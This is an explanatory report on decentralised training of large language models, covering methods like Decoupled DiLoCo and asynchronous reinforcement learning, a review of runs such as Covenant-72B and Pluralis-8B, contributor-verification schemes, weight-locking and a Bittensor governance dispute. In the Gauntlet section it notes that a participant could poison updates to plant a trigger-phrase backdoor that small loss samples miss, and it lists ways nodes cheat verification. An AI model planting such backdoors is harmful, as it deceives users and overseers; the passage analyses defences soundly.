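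The parts are called learners, and each trains a full copy of the model. A separate program called the syncer runs on ordinary processors and looks after the shared weights. It divides the model into 24 fragments and updates one of them at each step. For every update it waits only until a minimum number of learners, the quorum, has reported. Google usually set the quorum at one. The learners can train for two more steps before the updated fragment is due, which often leaves some spare time:

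spare time = 2 × step time − (time to reach quorum + time to synchronise)

The syncer spends part of this time waiting for more learners to report. It then averages their versions of the fragment, giving more weight to learners that have processed more text, and sends the result to everyone. A learner that has failed drops out of the average. If it returns after a long absence, it copies recent weights from a healthy learner.

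The grace window was essential. In one test, Google mixed two generations of its TPU chips and added artificial differences in speed. When the syncer waited for all eight learners, the chips did useful work 84% of the time. A quorum of one raised this to 100%, but the model's average score on image tests fell from 37.6 to 25.7, because most updates then came from a single learner. Adding the grace window brought the score back to 37.0 while the chips still did useful work 100% of the time.

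Google simulated the share of time that much larger clusters would spend on useful training, which it calls goodput. The simulation assumed one failure per chip per year. Elastic training, shown in the table, can drop the chips affected by a failure and continue with the rest after a pause to reorganise.

| Method | 150,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72% | 27% | 18% |
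| Elastic training | 88% | 58% | 40% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 8 learners | 98% | 88% | 80% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 16 learners | 99% | 93% | 86% |

Google's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), compares the 88% with the 27%. The 58% for elastic training is the fairer comparison, since that method already exists. The assumed failure rate is also arbitrary, and the real experiments ran on thousands of chips rather than millions.

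To see whether failures harmed the model, Google trained a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens while simulating the failures of a 1.2-million-chip cluster. The model averaged 69.8 on text tests, and one trained with elastic training under the same conditions averaged 69.7. In smaller tests, going from 8 learners to 16 made the model slightly worse, which fits the penalty Charles and colleagues found for adding nodes.

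The method also needs little bandwidth. In Google's simulation, eight data centres training a 5-billion-parameter model would need 0.84 gigabits a second between them, compared with 198 for ordinary training. Google then trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. Training was more than 20 times as fast as with ordinary synchronisation. According to the technical paper, this comparison is "somewhat contrived", because a company planning such a run would reserve more bandwidth in advance.

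Google owned everything used in these experiments, so the training was distributed but not decentralised. The design assumes that every learner can be trusted, and each learner is a large cluster. Still, volunteers' machines come and go much as failing chips do, and the method handles added learners well. When Google added twelve temporary learners to a base of four for half of the training work, the run finished in 62% of the usual time, compared with 80% for ordinary training with the same extra chips.

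### Reinforcement learning with out-of-date models

Reinforcement learning suits slow networks better than pretraining does, because most of the work is generating attempts, and a machine that generates them sends back only text. An attempt of 10,000 tokens is perhaps 40 kilobytes, which a home connection uploads in a fraction of a second.

The model's weights change after every training step, however, and the generating machines need the new ones. A 32-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per weight is 64 gigabytes, which takes 17 minutes to download at 500 megabits a second. If generation stopped for every download, the machines would be idle much of the time.

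In asynchronous reinforcement learning, training nodes update the model and publish the new weights. Generating nodes download these weights in the background while they keep producing attempts at tasks with an older version, often two to five steps behind, according to Epoch AI. Once the attempts are scored, the training nodes use them for the next update. Prime Intellect, a company that runs decentralised training projects, used more than 800 nodes in this way for its model INTELLECT-2.

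The delay means the training nodes must do some extra computing. They did not produce the attempts themselves, so they must run each one through the current model before calculating gradients. Attempts from an older version also reflect how that version behaved, so training on them becomes less reliable as the current model diverges from it. Epoch AI does not estimate how much quality is lost as a result.

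Prime Intellect moved even more of the work to the generating nodes by discarding attempts the model could not learn from. Its method compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces the better ones. If all of them succeed or all of them fail, none is better than the others, so the system discards the group and generates another. The generating nodes ended up using four times as much compute as the training nodes.

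These savings apply only to generation. A generating node doesn't need to store the optimiser's averages, but it still needs 64 gigabytes for the weights of a 32-billion-parameter model, unless it compresses them or splits them across machines. The training nodes still exchange gradients, so they need either fast links or the methods described above. Somebody also has to pretrain a capable model first, since a model that never solves a problem has no successes to learn from. INTELLECT-2 started from QwQ-32B, an existing open-weight model.

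### Combining the methods

Most of these techniques can work together, and some already have on fairly large models. DiLoCoX combines local steps, compression and sending data in the background. According to Import AI (2025), Jack Clark's newsletter on AI research, its developers reported that it can pretrain a 107-billion-parameter model over links of 1 gigabit a second, 357 times as fast as ordinary synchronisation and with negligible loss of quality. The speed-up is less impressive than it sounds, because nobody would attempt ordinary synchronisation on such slow links.

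Epoch AI estimates how much further the methods could go by starting from INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that Prime Intellect trained with 100 local steps and 8-bit messages. Sending only a quarter of the values, at 4 bits each, would cut the traffic eightfold, so the same connections could support a model eight times as large. That model would also need eight times as much text, so training it could use 64 times as much compute.

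That estimate leaves out the positions of the selected values. Recording which quarter of the weights a message covers takes at least 0.8 bits per weight, on top of one bit for the values themselves. This reduces the saving to a little over fourfold and the gain in compute to about 20-fold. But SparseLoCo already compresses much more than Epoch AI assumes, sending about 0.22 bits per weight. Although it exchanges data more often than INTELLECT-1 did, it needs eleven times less traffic per training step. The correction therefore doesn't undermine Epoch AI's optimism about bandwidth.

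Sending in the background would add more. INTELLECT-1's nodes trained for about 38 minutes and then exchanged data for 7. If the model grows by a factor of n, the exchange takes n times as long. Epoch AI assumes that a larger model would also have a larger cluster, which shortens the training between exchanges by a factor of n^0.7. The nodes can hide the whole exchange behind training as long as

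7n ≤ 38 / n^0.7

This allows n to reach about 2.7, which would mean roughly seven times as much compute. Epoch AI rounds n down to 2, which gives a model twice as large and four times as much compute.

It is less certain how the losses add up. Even Google's 5-billion-parameter test took only about 3 × 10²² FLOP, 1/17,000 of the estimated training compute for Grok 4. Larger decentralised runs had no identical centralised run for comparison, so differences in data and training recipe can hide or exaggerate a penalty. Epoch AI itself expects some of the techniques to fail at scale or in combination.

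Splitting each copy of the model across several machines might reduce the penalty for adding machines, if that penalty depends on the number of copies rather than the number of machines. With 100 machines sharing each copy, a network of 10,000 would hold only 100 copies, and the penalty would be about threefold instead of ninefold according to the equation from Google's experiments. Nobody has tested this on a network close to that size. A project that wanted to match Kimi K2.5, which took about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, would need nearly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP with a threefold penalty and more than 5 × 10²⁵ with a ninefold one.

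## What decentralised networks have trained so far

No network has yet attempted a run of that size. The most compute that independent owners have pooled to train one model is about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, for Covenant-72B. That is roughly a twelfth of the compute used to train Kimi K2.5. Developers also call several other runs decentralised, though some accept only approved participants while others admit anyone with a suitable machine. Many of the nodes are servers in professional data centres that communicate over the public internet.

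Some projects skip pretraining and instead train a finished open-weight model further, so most of the resulting model's ability comes from training that someone else paid for. The table marks these as later training. Its FLOP figures are estimated with a rule of thumb, six FLOP per parameter per token, except for Pluralis-8B, whose developer measured the total.

| Run | Date | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Participants and hardware | Who could join | Result |
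|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Oct–Nov 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 30 providers, up to 112 H100s | Approved list | MMLU 32.7 |
| Consilience | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | – | Approved list | MMLU 24.2 |
| INTELLECT-2 (later training) | May 2025 | 32 billion | – | – | Over 800 nodes, mixed chips | Anyone, to generate attempts | Small gains in maths and code |
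| Hermes 4.3 (later training) | 2025 | 36 billion | – | – | 24 nodes in data centres | – | Beat a centrally trained twin |
| Covenant-72B | From Sept 2025 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | At least 70 participants, 8 B200s expected from each | Anyone | MMLU 67.1 |
| Pluralis-8B | May–June 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10²² | 330 contributor nodes, mostly consumer cards, plus Pluralis's own | Anyone who passed checks | Loss slightly above a central run |
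| Pluralis-13B | Sept 2026 | 13 billion | 62 billion | 4.9 × 10²¹ | – | Anyone who passed checks | Systems test |

The MMLU scores come from Lidin and colleagues, who tested all the models the same way, without worked examples in the prompt. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing scores about 25.

### INTELLECT-1 and Consilience

In 42 days, Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, the first ten-billion-parameter model from a decentralised network. Thirty companies and individuals lent servers, each with eight H100s, in up to eight data centres across North America, Europe and Asia. The run began with four servers and reached 14 (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024, *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*). The servers spent 96% of their time computing when all were in the United States, and 83% when they spanned three continents. The chips ran at 36% to 41% of their peak speed, compared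 with 43% when they did not communicate.

Training continued smoothly when servers left one at a time. When four of twelve left at once, Prime Intellect went back to a saved copy of the model, because losing so many together can make training unstable.

The fairest comparison for the finished INTELLECT-1 model is Meta's LLaMA-7B from 2023, which was also trained on a trillion tokens. INTELLECT-1 scored higher on MMLU (37.5 against 35.1, with five worked examples in the prompt) but lower on HellaSwag (72.3 against 78.2), a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a passage. This is a modest result, because INTELLECT-1 was trained with about 1.4 times as much compute. The training text may explain some of the pattern, since more than half of it was web pages selected for their educational value, which probably help more with exam questions than with everyday situations.

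The chat version of INTELLECT-1 scored much higher on MMLU, at 49.9. But its developers had trained it partly on the output probabilities of Llama 3.1 405B, so some of that improvement came from computation done in Meta's data centres.

Nous Research, a company that makes open-weight models, then tried to train Consilience, a model four times larger, on its own network, Psyche. The company's *The Next Phase of Psyche* calls this the largest distributed pretraining run up to that time. Training Consilience used more than three times the compute of Meta's LLaMA-2-7B, but the model scored lower than LLaMA-2-7B on all seven tests that Lidin and colleagues ran, and it did no better than guessing on MMLU.

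Consilience's scores show that completing a large decentralised run is no evidence of a good model. They do not prove that the network was at fault, because a pretraining run can go wrong for many reasons, including its text and its learning rate. Nous said it had verified with this run that training over the internet was possible, and was now moving "from provability to performance". It went back to small experiments to find a better mix of text.

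### Covenant-72B

Covenant AI started training a 72-billion-parameter model on 12 September 2025. The group works on Bittensor, a network that pays people in cryptocurrency for supplying compute and other AI services. Anyone could join the run without approval, according to Covenant AI's *Checkpoint-One*, but a competitive participant needed a server with eight B200 chips, which costs several hundred thousand dollars. This ruled out almost everyone with an ordinary computer.

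On average, 24.4 nodes submitted updates each round, and the system used 16.9 of them. Covenant AI capped the number used at 20 per round and kept some nodes in reserve to replace any that left. Over the whole run, at least 70 different participants contributed to the weights.

The run needed several corrections. Fewer nodes took part than planned, so the team kept the learning rate (the size of each training step) constant for 13,500 steps so that the model could train on enough text. Late in the run the loss stopped improving much, and the team cut the outer optimiser's step size by 35%, which helped. The program that scored the updates sometimes ran out of memory, which could leave participants training from different versions of the model.

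Nodes spent 94.5% of their time computing, but that figure only accounts for time lost to exchanges. In each 20-minute period between exchanges, a node processed 30 batches of 192 passages, each 2,048 tokens long, or 11.8 million tokens. At six FLOP per parameter per token, that is about 530 trillion operations per second for each of the node's eight B200s, less than a quarter of the chip's peak 16-bit speed. Large centralised runs reach perhaps 40% of peak. Some of the shortfall may be waiting time, because the period had a fixed length and a node that finished early had to wait for the others.

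The token count is also uncertain. Nodes send only their compressed changes to the weights, so nobody else sees how much text they have processed. Covenant AI estimates the total from the number of active nodes and the expected speed of their hardware.

Lidin and colleagues compare the finished model with two that other developers trained in ordinary data centres. K2 is a fully open model from the LLM360 project, and LLaMA-2-70B is Meta's open-weight model from July 2023. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

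| | Covenant-72B | K2 (65 billion parameters) | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 4.8 × 10²³ | 5.5 × 10²³ | 8.4 × 10²³ |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
| OpenBookQA (basic science facts) | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
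| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 |

Covenant-72B scores higher than LLaMA-2-70B on MMLU, the result its supporters usually cite, and on ARC-Easy. It scores lower on the other five tests, but it was trained with only 57% as much compute.

Matching LLaMA-2-70B was respectable for a network of strangers, but by late 2025 it would have been easy for a developer with a well-run data centre, because methods and training text had improved in the two years since Meta released the model. At the threefold yearly gain in efficiency that Ho and colleagues estimated, a developer starting in September 2025 could have expected to match LLaMA-2-70B with about a tenth of its compute, whereas Covenant-72B used more than half. This comparison is somewhat harsh, because the estimate reflects progress at the leading developers, which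 keep some of their methods secret.

The models were also trained on different text. Covenant-72B was trained mainly on a recent, heavily filtered collection of web pages, then on 14 billion tokens of selected material that included instructions, code and mathematics. This last phase raised its scores on some of the harder tests and slightly lowered them on some easier ones. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fully controlled, and they suspect that differences in text and training recipe explain where their model scored lower. If so, the same differences could also explain why it scored higher on MMLU.

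Further training on example conversations turned Covenant-72B into a chat model, and its results were equally mixed. It scored higher than K2's chat version on IFEval, a test of following instructions (64.7 against 45.5), but lower on school mathematics problems (63.9 against 79.0). These scores depend heavily on the example conversations, so they are weaker evidence about the network than the earlier scores.

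### Pluralis-8B

Pluralis aimed to use much cheaper hardware. From 14 May to 23 June 2026, it trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model with the help of 330 contributor nodes, about 60 of which were active at any one time. Each node needed a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, 80 gigabytes of system memory and a download speed of 200 megabits a second. Avraham and colleagues excluded most data centre chips to show that the system could work without them.

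Many contributors were probably renting servers rather than using their own gaming computers. Nvidia's two top gaming cards, the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090, were in 55% of the nodes, and the rest used professional or data centre cards. The median node had 504 gigabytes of RAM, many times what a home computer has. Pluralis says its runs combine home machines with ones from cloud companies and rental marketplaces.

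Pluralis also supplied much of the compute. For the first 5,000 of 60,000 steps, only its own machines trained the model. After that, it ran the first and last of the seven stages alone on 24 machines, and placed four more machines in each of the five middle stages. The 24 machines had about 30% of the network's total rated speed. If Pluralis's other 20 machines were of the same type, it provided about 56% of the total and the contributors 44%.

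Even so, the contributors' share was large enough to test whether a network can survive constant turnover. Nodes joined 669 times and left 607 times, yet the network kept processing about 170,000 tokens a second. The speed dropped noticeably only twice, once when one stage lost many machines and once when too few programs were feeding text to the network. After many nodes left around step 40,000, the loss rose, then recovered within a few thousand steps.

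The 63% figure slightly understates the efficiency of Pluralis's network relative to a central H100 cluster, because Pluralis's model needs more arithmetic per token than Llama 3.1 8B, the model used on the H100s. By the more common measure, the share of peak speed that the chips reached, Pluralis's network achieved 24%, about the same as Covenant-72B.

Demand for places far exceeded supply. Computers at 612 internet addresses asked to join, and the system admitted 208 of them at least once. Pluralis could have added machines to the last stage, which was the slowest, but chose not to. Each extra copy of a stage makes it harder to keep the copies alike, and Avraham and colleagues judged that this would harm the model more than the extra speed would help.

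Pluralis stopped training after 500 billion tokens according to the paper (531.8 billion according to the Pluralis website), although it had set the learning rate schedule for about 1.3 trillion. Developers normally lower the learning rate towards zero at the end of a run, which improves the model noticeably. Pluralis-8B ended with the rate still above 60% of its peak, so the same network could have reached a lower loss than its final 2.41 with a shorter schedule. Avraham and colleagues wanted to test the system rather than produce a competitive model.

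The company's newest run, Pluralis-13B, dates from September 2026. It tested a new design in which nodes pass their results directly to each other instead of through separate coordinating machines. It was trained on only 62.4 billion tokens, far too few for a good model of its size. Its predecessor, Node0-7.5B, had been trained on 36.6 billion a year earlier. Although Pluralis-13B is larger than Pluralis-8B, it used less than a sixth of the compute.

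### Runs that began with a finished model

Prime Intellect made INTELLECT-2 by training QwQ-32B further with reinforcement learning. Anyone could contribute a machine to generate attempts at mathematics and programming problems (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, *INTELLECT-2*, 2025). Prime Intellect updated the weights on its own central cluster, so contributors' machines calculated no gradients.

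This division of labour worked well over the internet. Sending out 62 gigabytes of new weights took 14 minutes on average, and the network then took 22 to 29 minutes to return enough checked attempts for the next round. The central cluster took 21 or 22 minutes to train on each round, and the asynchronous method kept it from sitting idle for long.

INTELLECT-2 improved very little on QwQ-32B, the model it was trained from. Its score on the 2024 AIME, which has 30 problems, rose from 76.6 to 78.8, a gain of less than one problem. On the 2025 edition it rose from 64.8 to 64.9, and on a programming test from 66.1 to 67.8. Its score for following instructions fell from 83.4 to 81.5. It also failed to learn to keep its reasoning to a requested length, which was one aim of the training. Jaghouar and colleagues point out that QwQ-32B had already had extensive reinforcement learning, which left less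 to gain. INTELLECT-2 is poor evidence that a network can make a strong model stronger, though it is good evidence that strangers' machines can do most of the work in reinforcement learning.

Hermes 4.3 is Nous Research's version of Seed-OSS-36B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company ByteDance. Nous reports in *Introducing Hermes 4.3* that it is the company's first production model post-trained entirely on Psyche. The training used 24 nodes in data centres, which together processed 144,000 tokens a second. The nodes exchanged data while computing, and Nous reports that this made the run as fast as centralised training.

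Prime Intellect's next model was much stronger than INTELLECT-2, but the company did not train it on a decentralised network. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) reports that training used up to 512 of Nvidia's H200 chips, connected by InfiniBand, the fast networking that data centres use. The company started from Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-4.5-Air. The resulting model's score of 90.8% on the 2024 AIME shows what a small company can do with a good open-weight model and a rented cluster.

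### The claim to a 107-billion-parameter model

In March 2026, while the cryptocurrency press was celebrating Covenant-72B, the AI blockchain company 0G Labs (2026) announced that it had trained a larger decentralised model eight months earlier. The model, DiLoCoX-107B, has 48% more parameters than Covenant-72B, and 0G Labs called it the largest decentralised model on record.

The experiment was much smaller than the claim suggests. *DiLoCoX* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used 160 Nvidia A800 chips in 20 servers, with software limits on the connections to imitate a 1-gigabit internet link. Training ran for 4,000 steps on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with about 100 million words. At the reported speed of 3,728 tokens a second, the system would need more than nine years to process as much text as Covenant-72B was trained on.

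The 107-billion-parameter model finished with a loss of 4.20. A 1.3-billion-parameter model reached 4.27 with the same method and number of steps, so the larger one had hardly begun to benefit from its size. Ordinary synchronised training brought the large model to 3.90. The decentralised version's perplexity, the effective number of equally likely options for each token, was therefore about 35% higher (e^0.30 ≈ 1.35), though Qi and colleagues call the difference negligible. A difference of 0.30 is also several times the improvement a well-trained large model gets from a tenfold increase in compute.

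Qi and colleagues showed that their software could handle a model of this size over slow links. That result is useful, but it does not put DiLoCoX-107B ahead of Covenant-72B, because the model was trained on so little text that its size is not much of an achievement. 0G Labs has said that it is retraining the model in public and will release the weights.

### Quality at equal compute

Two of these projects trained the same model both ways, which is more informative than comparing it with older ones.

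Nous Research trained Hermes 4.3 once on an ordinary cluster and once on Psyche, a decentralised network. The Psyche version scored higher on a set of tests, and Nous published both models and their answers. But the cluster run used the AdamW optimiser and the Psyche run used Nous's own DisTrO, so any advantage may come from DisTrO, which a data centre could use too. With only one run of each, a small gain could also be due to chance. Post-training leaves so much of the original model intact that any harm from decentralised training would be hard to detect.

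Pluralis's central reference run lasted 27,000 steps, used the same text and reached a slightly lower loss than the decentralised run. Avraham and colleagues used the same compression and averaging methods in both. The result therefore suggests that mixed hardware, unreliable connections and departing nodes did little harm, but it doesn't measure any harm from the compression itself.

Covenant-72B matters most because of its scale, but it has no centrally trained twin. The closest substitute is K2, which used about 15% more compute and beat Covenant-72B on four of the seven tests, losing the other three. That result is hard to reconcile with a tenfold compute penalty for decentralised training, but not with a twofold one. Google's equation for DiLoCo implies that averaging 17 copies of a model takes about twice as much compute as training one, and its results for 2.4-billion-parameter models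 imply about 1.5 times as much. Covenant-72B used a different method, so its penalty could be smaller or larger. Better training text can easily hide a penalty of this size, since six years of improvements in text reduced the compute needed 12-fold in Dwarkesh Patel's experiment.

Someone could settle the question by retraining Covenant-72B on the same text in one data centre. The compute would cost around $700,000, assuming a price of about $2 per H100-equivalent hour and the usual 40% of peak speed.

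## How open networks check, pay and govern their contributors

Retraining Covenant-72B in one data centre would also remove the need to check strangers' work. A participant in an open network may send a useless update to collect a reward, copy another node's update, or try to damage the model. Honest participants also need a reason to contribute machines they could rent out elsewhere.

### How Gauntlet scores an update

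Covenant AI checked its contributors with a system called Gauntlet, which Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*. In each round, every node publishes its pseudo-gradient Δ. Participants called validators pick a few nodes at random and try out their updates on a copy of the model:

score = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D)

L is the loss, θ the shared weights, D a small random sample of training text and β a step size. If an update lowers the loss from 2.50 to 2.48, it scores 0.02. An update that raises the loss gets a negative score.

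These scores vary a lot between rounds, even for a node that always does the same work, and in Gauntlet's first live run the validators could test only five nodes per round. The order of the nodes within a round is more consistent, so Gauntlet ranks them and uses OpenSkill, a rating system designed for multiplayer games, to update a running rating for each. In a simulation, a node that trained on twice as much text as the others pulled clearly ahead, and one whose copy of the model was three rounds out of date fell behind.

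A copied update lowers the loss as much as the original, so Gauntlet needs another test to catch copying. It assigns each node its own text to train on, then compares the update's score on that text with its score on random text. The validator records +1 if the assigned text improved more and −1 if it improved less, and keeps a running average, μ. An honest node usually improves most on the text it has just trained on, so its μ is positive. A copier's update comes from training on someone else's text, which makes the result a coin toss and keeps μ near zero. The two measures are then multiplied:

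final score = μ × rating

The same test catches someone who registers several nodes and submits one update from all of them.

Validators also check many more nodes with tests that take less compute. An update must arrive on time and in the right format, and a few of the node's weights must match the validator's. Each failure multiplies μ by 0.75, so five failures in a row reduce it by about three-quarters.

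The network averages the updates from the highest-scoring nodes. One very large update could still wreck the model before its sender's rating fell. For Covenant-72B, Lidin and colleagues therefore scaled each update relative to the median update size, so a node that multiplied all its numbers by 1,000 would gain no extra influence.

The 2025 paper acknowledges that Gauntlet can miss malicious behaviour that its tests don't measure. The tests measure average loss on ordinary text. An attacker might send updates that lower this average but also train the model to misbehave in response to a rare phrase, which a small random sample would almost never contain. Nodes may also still be able to copy part of their work. Since the validator records only which text the model improved on more, a node could train briefly on its assigned text, add another node's update to its own just before the deadline,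 and probably pass.

Gauntlet rewards nodes for their results and doesn't require them to follow a fixed procedure. Participants may change the training software. In the first live run, the loss initially fell faster than in a comparable centralised run, which Lidin and colleagues take as a sign that participants had processed extra text or tuned their settings. Because participants could make such changes, nobody knows exactly how the model was trained.

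### Checking machines and checking answers

A Gauntlet validator needs the whole model to measure the loss, so Gauntlet doesn't suit a network like Pluralis's, where each contributor holds only one stage of the model. Pluralis screens participants before they join. As Avraham and colleagues describe it, a service called the Authorizer tests a machine's memory and connection, makes its owner log in, and checks that it runs an unmodified copy of Pluralis's software. It then assigns the machine to a stage and issues a signed credential that soon expires. Other nodes verify the signature themselves and refuse connections from any machine without a valid credential. Pluralis can expel a node by not renewing its credential.

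This screening keeps out slow machines and lets Pluralis ban known cheats, but it doesn't measure the quality of a node's gradients. It also relies on software running on a computer the participant controls, so a skilled attacker might be able to fake the result.

Answers generated for reinforcement learning are easier to check, because a validator can repeat the model's calculation. For INTELLECT-2, each node recorded a short fingerprint of the model's internal values after every 32 tokens. A validator then ran the finished text through the model and compared the fingerprints. Checking took as little as a hundredth of the time that generating the text did, because the model can process a finished text all at once but has to write one token at a time. *TOPLOC* (2025), which introduced the method, reports that the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision in its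 tests, with no false alarms.

Jaghouar and colleagues added checks for other ways to cheat:

- A node might write its answers with a small, cheap model and use the large one only to produce fingerprints. The large model would then give many of the chosen tokens a very low probability, and validators look for that pattern.
- A node might stop early, because short answers cost less. Validators accept an answer only if it reaches the maximum length or if the model gave the decision to stop a probability above 10%.
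- A node might choose easy problems. A formula based on its address and the training step therefore selects them, and the validator can repeat the selection.

Validators can save time by checking a random sample. Suppose they audit a share p of the batches, pay R for each accepted batch and charge a penalty P for each fake one. If faking a batch saves a node c, cheating loses money on average when

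p × (R + P) > c

If the network audits one batch in ten and a node saves almost as much as the reward by cheating, the penalty has to be about nine times the reward to deter cheating. An anonymous node could abandon its account to avoid paying, so the network would need to hold a deposit.

### Coins, fees and locked weights

Bittensor pays out a cryptocurrency called TAO. (Such coins are also called tokens, but they are unrelated to the tokens of text that a model reads.) The network is divided into subnets, each with its own service and coin. Bittensor regularly issues new coins, called emissions, and validators' scores determine how a subnet's emissions are shared among its nodes.

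The payment formula affects how people take part. According to *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025), participants on an earlier Bittensor subnet each trained a whole model and the winner took the entire reward, which encouraged participants to hoard their models. Gauntlet pays each node in proportion to the square of its score, measured from the lowest score in the group. If scores rose in proportion to computing power, ten chips in one node would earn ten times as much as the same chips split across ten nodes (10² = 100, compared with 10 × 1² = 10). Lidin and colleagues chose this formula to encourage fewer, stronger nodes, but it also favours whoever owns the most hardware.

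Covenant AI released Covenant-72B under the Apache licence, which lets anyone use the model commercially for free. The value of its contributors' rewards therefore depended on what investors would pay for TAO, not on income from the model. This way of funding rewards can work for a training run as cheap as Covenant-72B's, but a run the size of Grok 4's would cost about a thousand times as much.

Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026) of Pluralis argue in *Unextractable Protocol Models* that contributors to runs that large would need a share of the model's earnings. If the weights were free, anyone could host the model and keep the income. They propose that the weights stay within the network, which would charge users for access and divide the revenue among the people who trained the model. The code and training text could still be public.

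Splitting the model into stages only partly protects the weights, because an attacker could keep rejoining under new names until it had copied every stage. The network can't simply ban rejoining, because many contributors leave and come back, as 106 of the 208 admitted internet addresses did in Pluralis-8B.

Long and colleagues solve this by regularly changing neighbouring stages in ways that cancel out. Let V be the last weight matrix of one stage and U the first matrix of the next. The nodes choose a random invertible matrix T, make the following replacements, and then delete T:

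V → VT

U → T⁻¹U

The product VU is unchanged, so the model behaves as before. With single numbers instead of matrices, let V = 6, U = 2 and T = 3. Multiplying V by T gives 18 and dividing U by T gives 2/3, so the product is still 12. Someone who combined the old 6 with the new 2/3 would get 4, and the stolen model would produce nonsense. For a seven-stage model, doubling the length of an attack multiplies a small chance of success by 128 without these changes, but only by about 2 with them.

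In tests on models of up to about a billion parameters, 10,000 such changes had almost no effect on perplexity, and making one every 30 seconds slowed the model's answers by 3%. An attacker could try to repair a mismatched set of stages by training it further. This took at least 60% of the text needed to train the model from scratch, so a well-funded attacker could still save up to 40% of that text.

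The protection assumes that attackers control only a tiny share of the machines. That is a reasonable assumption about hobbyists but less so about a large company, which could contribute thousands of chips. Locking the weights also would not prevent paying users from distilling the model. As with a closed model, users could not run it on their own computers, modify it, or keep using it if the network shut down.

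### Who controls the training runs

Three runs that accepted contributions from strangers left very different amounts of control with their organisers.

| | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B | INTELLECT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | Open registration | Pluralis | Prime Intellect, after automatic checks |
| Checking | Validators | Pluralis, mainly at admission | Prime Intellect |
| Combining updates | Every participant | Pluralis's machines | Prime Intellect's cluster |
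| Access to the full weights | Every participant | Pluralis | Every generating node |

Covenant-72B spread control the most, but in the version of Gauntlet that Lidin and colleagues described in 2025, the validator with the largest deposit of coins chose which nodes' updates would count. Participants also exchanged all their updates through storage run by one company, Cloudflare. Covenant-72B's figure of at least 70 participants is a count of network identities. Lidin and colleagues call it a minimum because an identity can pass to a new owner, but one owner can also hold several identities, so the number of independent people is unknown.

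Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that Pluralis-8B "was not decentralized". The company ran the first and last stages alone. It also did all the averaging of weights, because a contributor that left partway through could have spoiled part of the result. Because the company had machines in every stage, it could assemble the complete model, which no contributor could do.

Outside contributors supplied a substantial minority of the computing. Between steps 20,000 and 30,000, they owned about 58% of the machines and, by the estimate given earlier, 44% of the network's rated speed. A May 2026 snapshot of Avraham and colleagues' public dashboard shows contributors with 8% of the rated speed and Pluralis with 92%, but it seems to date from around the time the run opened to the public. The 92% corresponds to about 52 Pluralis machines, close to the 56 the company started with.

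Contributors' share of the calculations was lower, because machines in the middle stages spent more time waiting for data. Multiplying each stage's rated speed by the fraction in use shows that Pluralis's first and last stages did about 44% of the work. If contributors' machines were as busy as Pluralis's machines in the middle stages, contributors did about 35%. Avraham and colleagues give no figure for the whole run, but if the later mix was typical, contributors supplied about 40% of the capacity and just under a third of the calculations, counting the steps before the run opened to them.

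### Covenant AI's break with Bittensor

In April 2026 a dispute broke out over who controlled Bittensor. Covenant AI ran three of its subnets, and the success of Covenant-72B had helped TAO rise about 90% in March. On 9 April Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, announced that the company was leaving. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Dare accused Jacob Steeves, Bittensor's co-founder and a co-author of the Gauntlet paper, of controlling a network presented as having no single ruler.

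Three people, known as the triumvirate, jointly manage upgrades to Bittensor. Dare alleged that Steeves effectively controlled this group and made changes whenever he chose. Dare also alleged that Steeves had stopped emissions to Covenant AI's subnets, taken away the company's power to moderate its own discussion channels, declared its infrastructure obsolete, and sold large amounts of coins to pressure it.

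Steeves replied the next day that he had no power to suspend emissions, The Block reported in *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). He had sold some of his coins in Covenant AI's subnets because, he said, the subnets weren't running and were set to destroy nearly all their rewards. The sales came to less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He admitted temporarily stopping Dare from deleting critical posts but said he had never removed Dare as a moderator. He said he wasn't sure what the charge about infrastructure meant, and he did not respond to the claim that he controlled the triumvirate.

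Both accounts of the emissions may be partly right. Trading in a subnet's coin changes how much the subnet receives, so a large holder can cut a project's income by selling, even without any special privilege. Neither account shows whether Steeves sold to punish Covenant AI.

Control over upgrades matters more for the network as a whole. On the day of Dare's announcement, a new website, Tao Papers, published what it said were internal documents from whistleblowers. According to Unchained, the site claims that 38 of Bittensor's 41 upgrades since 2023 came from systems that Steeves controlled, and that the other two members signed within minutes. If so, their approval was little more than a formality. BTC-ECHO's *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor* noted at the time that nobody had independently confirmed Covenant AI's allegations.

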